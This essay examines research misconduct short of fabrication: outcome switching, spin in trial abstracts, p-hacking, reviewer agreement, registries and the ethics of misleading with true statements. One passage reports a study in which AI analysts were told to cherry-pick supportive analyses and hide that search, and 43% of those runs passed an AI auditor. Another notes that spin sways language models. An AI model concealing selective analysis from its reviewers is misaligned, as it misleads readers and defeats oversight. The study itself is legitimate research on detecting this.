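The team found discrepancies in 58 of the trials and sent the journals a letter about each. The letters listed the discrepancies without commenting on the authors' motives or on whether patients might be harmed. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected all 31 letters they received between them. The *British Medical Journal* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online, and *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days.

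Some editors disagreed with the standard their journals had endorsed. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. Editors at *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect a study's main results.

Letters went out about 58 of the 67 articles, but those articles did not necessarily all seriously mislead their readers. One undisclosed discrepancy was enough for a letter, and many discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes. Articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported 27 of their 28 planned main outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess which changes would have altered a reader's view of the treatment.

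Even so, the editors' response fits poorly with the view that misleading reports go uncorrected mainly because they are hard to prove. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, and the team learned of only two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it recorded. The editors had clear evidence and often did not act on it. They were deciding whether to print a correction, which requires much less proof than a finding of misconduct. Some evidently thought the switching did not matter, which fits the moral explanation. But the team's letters also accused the journals of breaking their own commitments, so the editors had reputations to protect.

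### How often authors spin failed trials

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published the first systematic count of spin in 2010. They found misleading conclusions in more than half of a set of trials whose main outcome was not statistically significant, according to *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*.

Later counts vary by specialty. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* reports spin in the conclusions of 48% of abstracts and 54% of full articles from 93 trials of heart disease treatments. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* gives lower figures, 33% for abstracts and 40% for full articles, and cites a figure of 56% for psychology and psychiatry. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports the highest of these rates, with spin in 40 of 51 abstracts.

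One common technique in the dentistry abstracts was to compare patients' condition at the end of the trial with their condition at the beginning. Most people improve somewhat during a trial even if the treatment is useless, so an author can truthfully report a significant improvement and leave readers to assume that the treatment caused it. The proper test is whether treated patients improved more than the control group.

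These percentages apply only to trials that failed on their main outcome, so they don't mean that half of all medical articles contain spin. They are also based on the broad definition of spin, so reviewers counted abstracts that emphasised a successful subgroup or secondary outcome, even if the abstract also gave the disappointing result. The figures depend on reviewers agreeing about what is misleading.

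### Experiments on readers

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), usually called the SPIIN trial, is the best-known test of whether spin influences readers. Researchers took published abstracts with spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials that had failed on their main outcome, and wrote a version of each without spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians with research experience to read one version or the other and rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10.

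Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. They also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, which suggests that some clinicians were suspicious.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of the pairs of original and rewritten abstracts. The trial found no significant difference between a breast cancer drug and an existing treatment in how long patients went before their disease got worse (p = 0.43). The original abstract described the new drug as "at least as effective" as the existing one. This claim was too strong, because the confidence interval allowed for a rate of progression up to 14% higher with the new drug. The rewritten abstract described the drug as "not more effective".

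Besides changing the wording, the rewriters added the death rates in each group, which the original abstract had left out, and removed one of its more favourable comparisons. The SPIIN trial therefore measured the combined effect of spin and selective reporting, and can't show how much of the 0.71 points came from wording alone.

Shinohara and colleagues (2017) tested the wording of conclusions separately, in a study of Japanese primary care doctors that used five abstracts of psychiatric trials. Every version of an abstract stated the main outcome and its result, and only the conclusion differed. The 567 doctors whose answers they analysed rated the treatment almost the same whether or not the conclusion was overstated, with a difference of 0.07 points out of 10 (interval −0.28 to 0.42). Doctors who read an overstated conclusion rated it about one point less valid, so on average they noticed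 that something was wrong with it.

The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because their intervals overlap. Shinohara and colleagues studied different doctors and a different branch of medicine, and some of the overstated conclusions they tested were mild. One reported that the treatment had failed to relieve the main symptoms before mentioning possible small improvements in sleep and mood. But Shinohara's results suggest that doctors can largely resist a slanted conclusion if the abstract clearly reports the result that matters.

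The hypothetical "promising" article, which reports every result, is more like Shinohara's abstracts than those in SPIIN. The evidence that it would mislead a doctor is therefore weaker than the evidence that selective reporting would, and the federal definition already covers much selective reporting.

However, an average can hide differences between readers. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the Japanese data in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*. Of the 286 doctors who read an overstated conclusion, 127 rated its validity at least 5 out of 10. Doctors who had been in practice longer were more likely to do so. Those who had led clinical research were less likely to, but they also tended to give sound conclusions lower ratings.

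Spin had a far larger effect in an experiment by Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*. They invented a trial of two back pain drugs and asked 297 people, four fifths of them students, whether one drug was better than the other. When the result was not significant (p = 0.06), the median answer on a seven-point scale was 1 without spin and 6 with it. When the result was significant (p = 0.04), spin made no difference, because nearly everyone agreed that one drug was better even without spin.

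The spun version of that abstract also added favourable subgroup results and removed the statement that the difference was not significant. Readers of the plain version were arguably misled too, because its caution left them too pessimistic about the drug. Most of them firmly rejected the idea that one drug was better, even though the estimated benefit was the same in every version and a p-value of 0.06 is not strong evidence that two drugs are equal.

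Patients may be easier to sway than doctors. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) showed news stories about drugs to 900 people, most of them patients. Those who read a story with spin rated the drug as more likely to help, by 1.7 points out of 10 for laboratory and animal research, 1.8 for early human studies and 2.3 for large randomised trials.

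The researchers had added warnings to the stories without spin, such as that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients, so the warnings may explain some of the difference. Journalists wrote these stories, but Boutron and colleagues cite evidence that spin in the news often begins in the scientific article or its press release. Software can also pass on spin. Yun and colleagues found that spin swayed all 22 of the older language models they tested more than it swayed the SPIIN clinicians.

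### Whether the damage exceeds that of fraud

The National Academies' suggestion that these practices might do more damage than misconduct concerns their total effect.

A single fabricated article can usually do more harm than a p-hacked one, because a fabricator can invent an effect of any size. A p-hacker has to work with real data and has less room to mislead in a larger study. To be significant, a difference must reach about 0.4 standard deviations with 50 people in each group, but only about 0.16 with 300. A p-hacker with a large sample can still get a false positive, but the effect will usually be small, and a careful reader may see that it hardly matters.

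Selective reporting can come closer to fabrication. A reader who sees one favourable outcome, and doesn't know that ten others failed, is no more likely to spot the problem than a reader of invented data. If the drug is useless, both readers will wrongly believe that it works. In the antidepressant trials, by contrast, selective reporting exaggerated a real benefit.

Spin is probably the least harmful of these practices when the article reports its main result clearly and the readers are doctors. They can check the spin against the result, and in Shinohara's experiment they seemed to do so. Patients who rely on the news often don't have that information.

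The argument that p-hacking, selective reporting and spin do more total damage than fabrication therefore rests mainly on how common they are. In the Dutch survey, researchers who frequently left valid negative studies unpublished outnumbered those who had fabricated data by about four to one. If that is right, fabrication does more total damage only if the average fabricator does more than about four times as much harm as the average researcher who frequently leaves such studies unpublished. That is quite possible, but nobody seems to have estimated how the two harms compare.

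Existing measurements don't allow a fair comparison of p-hacking, selective reporting and spin, because they use different scales. Simulations give the chance of a false positive, audits count discrepancies, and experiments measure how readers rate a treatment. A fair comparison would need to measure the effects of each practice, and of fabrication, in a common unit, such as the number of patients who received a worse treatment as a result.

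Very little research has examined how these practices affect readers. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review of 35 reports, includes only two that examined the effect of spin on readers, and only one of those concerned real decisions. It compared journal articles on anxiety drugs with the FDA's reviews, and found that the FDA had judged three trials with spin in their published reports to be questionable or negative. The FDA had the full results and was not misled. No one has measured whether doctors who had only the articles prescribed the drugs more often, or whether their patients did worse.

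## Whether investigators can agree that a report is misleading

A misconduct panel can't punish researchers for a misleading report, however harmful, unless its members agree that the report misleads. If the present rules rarely punish spin because it is hard to prove, trained people should often disagree about whether a report contains spin, and better records should lead to more punishment.

### What a panel has to establish

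When a panel suspects that someone altered data, it can compare two things that ought to match, such as a published image and the original file. Harvard University had evidence of this kind against Francesca Gino, a professor of business. The behavioural scientists Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, writing as Joe Leif Uri (2026), report in *Data Falsificada #5* that investigators found a private spreadsheet on Gino's computer with some cells highlighted. In the published data, highlighted values had changed from 0 to 1, which favoured the authors' hypotheses. Harvard dismissed Gino, who has denied falsifying data. The investigators still had to work out who changed the cells, but they could see that the values had changed without relying on a theory of psychology.

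If researchers ran an analysis and left it out of their article, a panel must establish that the analysis existed and then decide whether omitting it made the article inaccurate. An email or a file of code can settle whether the analysis existed. Whether the omission made the article inaccurate is partly a matter of judgment, but the judgment is often easy, as when the missing analysis is of a trial's main outcome.

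A panel that suspects spin has to decide how strong a conclusion the article's numbers justify and how readers will understand the authors' words. Comparing the article with the original files can't settle either question, because the numbers in the article are correct.

*Critical evaluation of the guidelines of the Finnish Advisory Board* describes a research institute that investigated one of its own publications. The institute accepted that the publication's conclusions were exaggerated, but in 2014 its director decided that nobody had violated the rules. Finland's national research integrity board later said that exaggeration of this kind appeared to be a matter for scientific debate. Disagreement about whether the conclusions were exaggerated therefore doesn't explain the outcome. But the institute never specified what it meant by "exaggerated conclusions", and a panel would need to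 define the term before it could punish anyone for them.

### How well trained reviewers agree about spin

Researchers who count spin usually have two people read each article independently, and they report how often the two agree. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two people who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Most of these researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

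Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict.

Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026), in *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, show why agreement should be corrected for chance. Two reviewers checked the abstracts of 160 trials for seven kinds of spin. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether an abstract hid a main outcome that favoured the control group, but the chance-corrected score (kappa) was only 0.10. Hardly any abstracts had this fault, and two people who each marked about 4% of abstracts at random as having it would have agreed about 92% of the time.

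Two studies of other material give higher figures for agreement than most of those from the physiotherapy trials. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* gives kappas from 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the section of the article. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, the average kappa was 0.56.

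| Study | What the reviewers judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Tier and colleagues | Failing to mention side effects and other harms | 0.78 |
| Tier and colleagues | Focusing on significant results other than the main outcome | 0.60 |
| Tier and colleagues | Leaving out main outcomes | 0.48 |
| Tier and colleagues | Presenting a non-significant main outcome as a success | 0.35 |
| Tier and colleagues | Recommending a treatment without a worthwhile effect | 0.28 |
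| *Level and Prevalence of Spin* | Any spin in the abstract's conclusion | 0.73 |
| *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials* | Spin, average across ratings | 0.56 |

In the physiotherapy trials, reviewers mostly agreed more about what an abstract left out than about how it interpreted the results. Their disagreements about recommendations often involved vague, hopeful phrases, and Tier and colleagues give "seems promising in gait rehabilitation" as an example. The hypothetical article that called a failed drug "promising" would therefore be one of the harder cases for a panel to judge.

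Poor reporting caused some of the other disagreements. More than a quarter of the physiotherapy trials did not name a main outcome, and some measured more than 20 outcomes, so the reviewers could not easily tell whether an abstract had hidden the main one. The heart disease reviewers had an easier job because they read only leading-journal trials that had a clearly identified main outcome and had failed on it.

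Kappa has no fixed threshold for good enough agreement. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* uses a scale that calls values from 0.60 to 0.79 "substantial", while Tier and colleagues call the same range "moderate". The share of verdicts that would depend on the reviewer is more helpful. About half of the heart disease abstracts had spin in their conclusions. At that rate, a kappa of 0.73 means two reviewers disagree about roughly one abstract in seven. That much disagreement is acceptable for estimating how common spin is, but an accused researcher could fairly object to it.

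A panel could do better than two people working alone, because its members would discuss the case and hear from the author. The reviewers in these studies also settled their disagreements by discussion. Because the studies covered only spin, they can't show how much more readily people agree about fabrication.

Reviewers agree far better when they have a narrower question. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, had two people read 250 abstracts of cancer trials and decide whether each trial had succeeded on its main outcome. They agreed on 243, and simple mistakes accounted for the other seven. Koechli and colleagues suggest asking whether readers can clearly recognise the main result in an article's conclusion. A journal could enforce that rule without deciding what "promising" means. The rule would catch conclusions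 that omit the failure, but not those that mention it and then call the drug promising anyway.

### Software that looks for spin

Automatic detection might remove the problem of disagreement, since one program can apply the same standard to every article. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and tested it on 60 abstracts that experts had already classified. The model flagged every abstract with spin and wrongly flagged 9% of those without it. It then flagged 296 of 663 abstracts from leading psychiatry journals.

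If the error rates were the same for the psychiatry abstracts, about one in eight flags would be wrong. The real figure could be higher, because the test abstracts were the original and rewritten versions from the SPIIN trial, which were probably easier to tell apart than ordinary abstracts.

Koechli and colleagues looked for spin indirectly by having a language model classify each cancer trial as a success or a failure, first from the conclusion alone and then from the whole abstract. If the model classified a failed trial as a success from the conclusion alone, they took this as a sign of possible spin. The method picked out ten trials. Six of the conclusions didn't mention the main outcome, and two others blurred it with better results. The remaining two were false alarms, because the model had treated the control as the treatment being tested. Koechli and colleagues acknowledge that there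 is "no ground truth" for spin, so a program can only learn to imitate people's judgments of it.

Outcome switching should be easier for software to detect, since it involves comparing two descriptions. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested whether small language models could tell if a planned outcome matched a reported one. The best combination was right 90% of the time, but always answering "different" would have been right 79% of the time. The best combination also missed about a fifth of the true matches, and each of those mistakes could look like evidence against an honest author. Much larger models are now available and would probably do better, but someone still has to decide what counts as a match. The human annotator accepted "glycaemic control" as a match for a particular blood sugar test, but not "systolic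 BP" for "blood pressure".

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) treats overstatement as a matter of degree. Its software scores claims in machine-learning papers from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). The scores agreed fairly well with those of two human evaluators on 30 claims (0.62 on a statistic similar to kappa). Scores like these could help an editor ask for more careful wording. But a misconduct rule would need a cut-off, and there is no obvious reason to punish an author for a claim that scores 0.7 but not for one that scores 0.6.

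### When honest analysts get different answers

Analysts also disagree about what the numbers should be. In the best-known demonstration, published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, according to Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The teams made different but reasonable choices, such as which other facts about the players to adjust for.

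The organisers of such projects may have picked unusually contentious questions. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, dealt with this by drawing a random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts re-examined one claim from each study, producing 504 new analyses. Only 34% gave nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match the original result.

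Suppose a panel accuses an author of p-hacking, and the author shows that two of five independent experts would have analysed the data the same way. The panel can't then call the published analysis indefensible, so it has to show that the author tried the alternatives, saw that they failed and didn't report them. P-hacking is dishonest because the search is hidden, even though the resulting analysis may be defensible.

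The new analyses do contain a hint of selection. The average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.49 in the new analyses. The original authors may have favoured larger effects, or the new analysts may have favoured smaller ones, and Aczel and colleagues can't tell which. Even if the original authors were responsible, an average over many studies doesn't identify anyone who p-hacked.

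### Using AI analysts to look for cherry-picking

Organising dozens of human teams is too slow and expensive for a misconduct inquiry, but AI systems can now produce a similar range of results cheaply. Bertran and colleagues ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, including the one about red cards. The hypothesis and the quantity to estimate were fixed for each run, but the AI analyst chose how to clean the data and which statistical model to use. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected it if the methods were unsound. About two thirds passed. Among the runs that passed for an American election survey, some estimates were positive and others negative.

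Some AI analysts were told that the hypothesis was probably false, and others were told to search for whatever analysis supported it best. The second group supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. Screening by the auditor only narrowed this gap. The most aggressive instructions also told the AI analyst not to mention the search in its report, and 43% of those runs still passed the audit. Some of them may have been sound despite the instructions. But if an auditor with a complete record approves so many of these runs, a panel that has only the published article will probably miss more misleading reports.

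A panel could try to use the range of defensible results as evidence. Suppose it runs 1,000 defensible analyses of a trial, and the published result is more favourable than 990 of them. Suppose also that a tenth of researchers search for the most favourable analysis and always end up in the top 1%, while the rest land anywhere in the range by chance. Of every 1,000 researchers, 100 searchers and about nine others would report a result that extreme. About 92% of such results would therefore be cherry-picked, which would easily meet the "more likely than not" standard.

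However, nobody knows what share of researchers search in this way. Honest researchers don't choose analyses at random either, because they follow the habits of their field, which may happen to give favourable results. The calculation also depends on which analyses the panel counts as defensible. Like a p-hacker choosing among analyses, an accuser could choose that list to make almost any result look extreme.

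Early attempts to check published work suggest that such lists are not yet reliable enough for an accusation. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), experts reviewed ten alternative analyses that AI systems had flagged as possibly changing a paper's conclusions. Nine did not show an important change under a defensible alternative, and one needed further review. The AI analysts also flagged different things, and 41 of the 55 affected findings were identified by only one analyst. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers analysed each paper once and had a single AI auditor rate the choices, so they don't know how much a second attempt would have differed.

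Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, came closer to proving that reports were misleading. They had AI agents list and run the reasonable ways to analyse the data behind ten papers from a leading management journal. Some published conclusions held in every valid analysis and others in none. In five of the papers, the authors said a result was robust, but their own data did not support this. A panel can check such a factual claim much more easily than it can check whether an analysis was the best choice. These authors may still have run a few checks that supported the result and honestly believed they were enough. Gao and Xiao did not name the papers, to protect the authors' reputations.

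### What a pattern of p-values can prove

Other methods test for p-hacking using published p-values. The best known is the p-curve, which plots the statistically significant p-values from a group of studies. If there is no real effect, these p-values should be spread evenly, with a fifth below 0.01 and another fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. If there is a real effect, and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, about three quarters should be below 0.01 and only about 3% between 0.04 and 0.05. A cluster of p-values just under 0.05 is suspicious because researchers who adjust an analysis until it becomes significant tend to stop there.

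But about 27 in every 1,000 of those honest studies would give a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, so a panel can't punish someone for publishing one such result.

If one author had published 20 articles and nearly all the main p-values were just under 0.05, chance would be a poor explanation. But the articles may have had different co-authors, and the p-curve doesn't show who ran the analyses or which articles are affected. An evenly spread curve is even weaker evidence of p-hacking, because it can arise if honest researchers test many useless treatments and journals publish only the successes. Some kinds of p-hacking also leave no cluster of p-values just under 0.05, as the simulations in *Big little lies* showed. A p-curve can give a university good reason to ask for an author's files, which are much more likely to settle the matter.

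### Preregistration, registries and shared code

Better records can replace some arguments about judgment with facts that anyone can check. If authors say that they always regarded fatigue as the main outcome of their trial, readers can check that claim against the plan in a trial registry. Preregistration does the same for the choice of analysis, and shared code lets readers see how the authors got from the data to the result.

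These records have gaps at the stage where p-hacking is easiest to hide. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes teams' attempts to reproduce 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. The results were fully reproducible in 58% of cases when the teams began with the final dataset, but in only 28% when they began with the raw data. The missing steps included cleaning the data and excluding participants. A failure to reproduce a result is not evidence of dishonesty, but a researcher could drop participants who weakened a result at this stage, and there might be nothing unusual in the shared code.

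Pörtner, in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, also found that the early steps matter. When 146 teams estimated the same effect, giving them a shared research design made them agree less, partly because some teams did not follow it correctly. They agreed more once they also had to prepare the data the same way. A preregistered plan that specifies the statistical test but not how to clean the data therefore leaves researchers a lot of freedom.

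Access to data and code also can't show that an analysis suited the question. BishopBlog's *Trust in data* (2026) makes this point about the World Bank, which now publishes both for its reports. A reader may be able to reproduce every number in a report and still have good reason to reject its conclusions.

There is little sign that punishment for outcome switching became common once registries made it easy to document, which suggests that proof is not the only obstacle. In the COMPare audit, journals declined to publish most of the letters about undisclosed changes. The prosecution of W. Scott Harkonen is a partial exception because the drug trial's written plan helped to convict him, but prosecutors also had testimony about what he knew. None of the American misconduct findings against David Anderson, Colleen Skau and Brian Wansink depended mainly on a registry.

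The lack of punishment for outcome switching suggests that difficulty of proof doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't show that authorities consider the practice harmless. A registry can prove that an outcome changed, but not who changed it, whether they meant to hide the change or whether it misled anyone. Most registries also have no staff assigned to compare their entries with published articles and report the differences to universities.

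Tier and colleagues found no clear difference in the amount of spin between registered and unregistered trials. Registration therefore appears to do little about spin, as predicted by the explanation that rules rarely punish spin because investigators have trouble agreeing on whether a report is misleading.

### Proving intent

Fabrication is often strong evidence of intent, because a researcher is unlikely to invent thirty patients by accident. Writing as chair of the Society for Neuroscience's ethics committee, Mason (2014) called fabrication wrong "regardless of circumstance" in *The Role of Intent*. A misleading analysis or conclusion, however, could come from dishonesty, a mistake or a sincere difference of opinion, and the published article may be identical in each case.

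If a panel treats a mistake or a disagreement as misconduct, an innocent researcher may spend months defending their work. Others may avoid novel research, as critics of the old catch-all clause feared. A panel can reduce this risk by identifying the standard the researcher supposedly broke and asking whether competent people in the field dispute it. If they do, the accusation is probably about a scientific disagreement.

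In a p-hacking case, a panel may easily prove what the researcher did but struggle to prove what they understood. Someone who ran twelve analyses and published one knew about the other eleven, but may not have known that this made a false positive much more likely, since many psychologists once thought such habits did little harm. Recklessness under the current HHS rule requires a known risk, so real ignorance is a defence. That defence is less believable if the researcher had taken a course on p-hacking or a referee had warned them about it before publication.

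Journals could ask authors to declare that they have reported every outcome they measured and every analysis they ran. This would make it easier to prove that an author knowingly misled readers. An author who signed the declaration but hid eleven analyses would have made a false statement, and a panel with the code could prove it. Some authors would sign without reading, but they would find it harder to claim that nobody had told them what to disclose.

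A declaration of this kind would not work for spin. An author who signs a statement that the conclusions are fair can always say they believed it, and someone who has spent ten years developing a drug may well still believe it is promising after a failed trial. To disprove this, a panel would need evidence of what the author thought, such as an email, an earlier draft with a franker conclusion, or the testimony of a colleague who objected.

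## The case for and against making misleading reports misconduct

Panels occasionally find an email or early draft showing that an author meant to mislead. Under the present US definition, that evidence can't support a misconduct finding against someone who reported every result and only slanted the conclusion. Whether to widen the definition depends partly on how wrong it is to mislead readers with true statements, and partly on how a wider rule would affect researchers who haven't misled anyone.

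### Fanelli's proposal

Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, called for a much wider rule in *Redefine misconduct as distorted reporting* (2013), a one-page comment in *Nature*. According to *Redefining misconduct*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, he argued that institutions discover and punish only the most egregious cases, so journals and misconduct investigators should look less at what scientists do and more at what they communicate. He wanted them to make it impossible for scientists to "lie by omission".

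Editors and referees would mainly check that authors had followed reporting guidelines, which are published lists of what an article must contain. They would reject an article if its authors refused to comply or could not.

A guideline lets a checker judge an article by what it contains rather than by what readers will believe. In the hypothetical drug trial, the authors published one significant secondary outcome and left out the other ten results. A checker using a guideline such as CONSORT would ask whether the article gives the registered main outcome, whether it gives the other planned outcomes, and whether it explains any change. The answer to each question is no, and nobody has to argue about whether the article "misleads". The authors would have an excuse only if they could show that the guideline did not apply to them.

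The obvious objection is that too many people would be guilty. If every departure from a guideline were misconduct, most of the papers in the COMPare audit would qualify. A rule could avoid this by keeping the current requirements of a significant departure and a culpable state of mind. Fanelli's plan would also catch most omissions before publication, when an author can still add the missing outcome. But the plan relies on editors to enforce guidelines, and the journals in the COMPare audit had endorsed CONSORT without enforcing it.

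*Promoting Virtue or Punishing Fraud*, which compares ways of talking about research integrity, mentions Fanelli's proposal and describes a common objection that the broadest definitions of misconduct leave researchers unable to tell what the rules are or when someone deserves punishment. This objection is weaker against a checklist than against a general ban on unethical behaviour. It still applies to the word "distorted" wherever no guideline settles what it means. A list of required facts can't settle whether calling a result "promising" distorts it when the authors reported that result in full.

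### Resnik's case for caution

In *Is it time to revise the definition of research misconduct?* (2019), the bioethicist David Resnik considered whether the federal definition should include deceptive statistics, undisclosed conflicts of interest, sabotage and sexual harassment. He found none of the arguments for adding them convincing "at this point in time", but thought that universities, professional societies and journals might have better reasons to widen their own definitions.

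By deceptive use of statistics, Resnik meant choosing a model or test that favours the desired hypothesis while obscuring the assumptions behind it. In a summary of his article, the American law firm Hinckley Allen warns that a rule against this could be a slippery slope, since it could apply to a wide variety of studies. Every analysis involves choices, and authors rarely choose the option that makes their results look weakest. A rule could avoid this problem by punishing concealment rather than the choice itself. Authors could still prefer one model, but they would have to disclose that five others had failed.

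Resnik suggested four questions to ask before adding an offence to the misconduct rules. The table applies them to three practices, using the evidence on opinion, harm and how far assessors agree.

| Resnik's question | Hiding a registered outcome | Hiding failed analyses | Spin with all results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people widely regard it as highly unethical? | Most call it wrong, though less bad than fabrication | Most call it wrong, though less bad than fabrication | Little evidence |
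| Does it seriously threaten the integrity of science? | Yes | Yes, if the search was extensive | Less clearly, at least with expert readers |
| Can a rule define it clearly? | Yes | Yes, as a failure to disclose | Not yet |
| Is existing enforcement inadequate? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hiding a registered outcome does well on this test, but the federal definition of misconduct already covers it if the omission misleads readers. New wording would not make institutions enforce a rule they seldom use now. New wording might help more with hidden analyses, because many researchers don't realise that a discarded analysis counts as an omitted result. Spin does worst on the test, mainly because nobody has written a definition of it that assessors apply consistently.

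Hinckley Allen also quotes Resnik's point that organisations other than the government "do not need to meet the same standards of legal due process". That makes it easier for a journal or a society to adopt a broad rule, but the accused may lose a career under a vaguer rule with fewer protections. Public universities in the United States are arms of the state, so they don't have the same freedom as private ones.

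Some journal editors already define misconduct more broadly. According to *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' list of misconduct is "not necessarily limited to" fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and includes purposeful failure to disclose relationships and activities. The committee adds that some people consider it misconduct not to publish a clinical trial, but does not say whether it agrees.

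In *From Baltimore to Bell Labs* (2003), Resnik had earlier defined misconduct as a serious and intentional violation of accepted scientific practices, commonsense ethical norms or research regulations. Only fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and interference with a misconduct investigation would be punishable. A scientific community could then condemn a deliberate deception as misconduct without proving it to the standard that a penalty requires.

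It is unclear how Resnik's definition of misconduct would apply to misleading reports. It excludes "ethically questionable research practices", yet someone who hides a failed outcome to deceive readers has surely violated a commonsense ethical norm on purpose. A panel would have to decide which description fits, although the definition was supposed to settle that. The label is also a penalty in itself, because a university that announced a finding of misconduct could end the researcher's career even if it imposed no sanction.

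### Whether the reader shares the blame

Most survey respondents judged selective reporting less harshly than fabrication. Philosophers have debated whether this kind of leniency is justified, usually by comparing lies, which the speaker knows to be false, with true statements meant to mislead.

In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Bishop likens p-hacking to "paltering", a term from negotiation research for misleading people with true statements. Suppose a buyer asks whether a car has ever had problems. The seller, who has twice had a mechanic fix it, replies that it started perfectly last week in freezing weather. In the research Bishop cites, negotiators were more willing to palter than to lie, but potential buyers thought paltering only marginally less immoral than lying. People may judge the practice more kindly when they expect to benefit from it.

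A traditional argument for treating misleading more leniently than lying is that the listener shares the responsibility. Unlike a liar, a misleader gives you their word only for something true, and you draw the false conclusion yourself. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, finds versions of this argument in several philosophers influenced by Kant, and rejects it.

Berstler points out that the listener has usually interpreted the speaker correctly. The buyer understood that the seller meant to suggest the car was reliable. The buyer's mistake was to trust the seller, as it is for the victim of a lie. The listener's extra mental work doesn't make the speaker less to blame either. If you send a friend one false message in plain writing and hide another in a word puzzle, your friend works harder to read the hidden one, but you are no less to blame for it.

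A victim's carelessness does not excuse someone who relied on it. Berstler imagines a builder, Pam, who puts warning signs around a dangerous site. If Gertrude ignores them and breaks her leg, Pam has a good defence. But if Pam knows that Gertrude always defies warnings, and puts up the signs to lure her in, the defence fails even though Gertrude acted foolishly.

The shared-responsibility argument is weaker still for selective reporting in research. The car buyer can repeat the question or take the car to a mechanic, but a doctor reading about one outcome with p = 0.03 can't ask about ten others that the article never mentions. A doctor who concludes from the printed evidence that the drug probably works has reasoned sensibly and can't be blamed for a careless inference.

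The argument is stronger when an article reports all eleven results and calls the drug "promising". An expert can check the word against the numbers, though most patients can't. An author who expects most people to read only the conclusion, and writes it for them, is in much the same position as Pam with her signs.

### Whether lying is worse for another reason

In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Jennifer Saul argues that, other things being equal, misleading someone is no better than lying to them. Barber (2019) sets out her reasoning in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*. If the distinction matters morally, it must be because of a difference in outcome, motive or method. A lie and a misleading truth can have the same outcome and motive. That leaves only the method, which matters no more than whether an attacker uses a gun or a knife.

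Barber objects that methods sometimes matter. Stealing a neighbour's bicycle is wrong even if the neighbour would have given it to you had you asked. But he agrees with Saul that the difference between saying something false and hinting at it does not matter in this way.

Barber also considers whether lies are worse because a liar is easier to catch. He imagines two shoplifters. One disables a security tag, which leaves visible damage. The other drops goods carelessly into a bag and, if stopped, pretends to have forgotten to pay. The second is much harder to convict, but Barber thinks both have done equal wrong. A researcher who invents patients resembles the first thief, and one who spins a failed trial resembles the second. If he is right, the difficulty of proving spin may justify different rules for the two researchers, but it is not evidence that one behaved better.

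Other philosophers see a moral difference between lying and misleading but disagree about which is worse. Clea Rees argues in *Better lie* that misleading is generally worse because it exploits a listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means. Berstler replies that liars exploit the same willingness to cooperate when they expect people to believe them.

Berstler thinks lying is worse than misleading because it is unfair. Sentences have stable meanings only because most people assert them when they believe them, and most listeners trust them. A liar benefits from this arrangement without contributing to it. No such convention connects praise for a car's cold starts with a clean repair history, so a seller who uses that praise to suggest a clean history doesn't break one. Viebahn objects that some lies are not unfair in this sense, and that fairness is not the only moral difference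 between lying and misleading.

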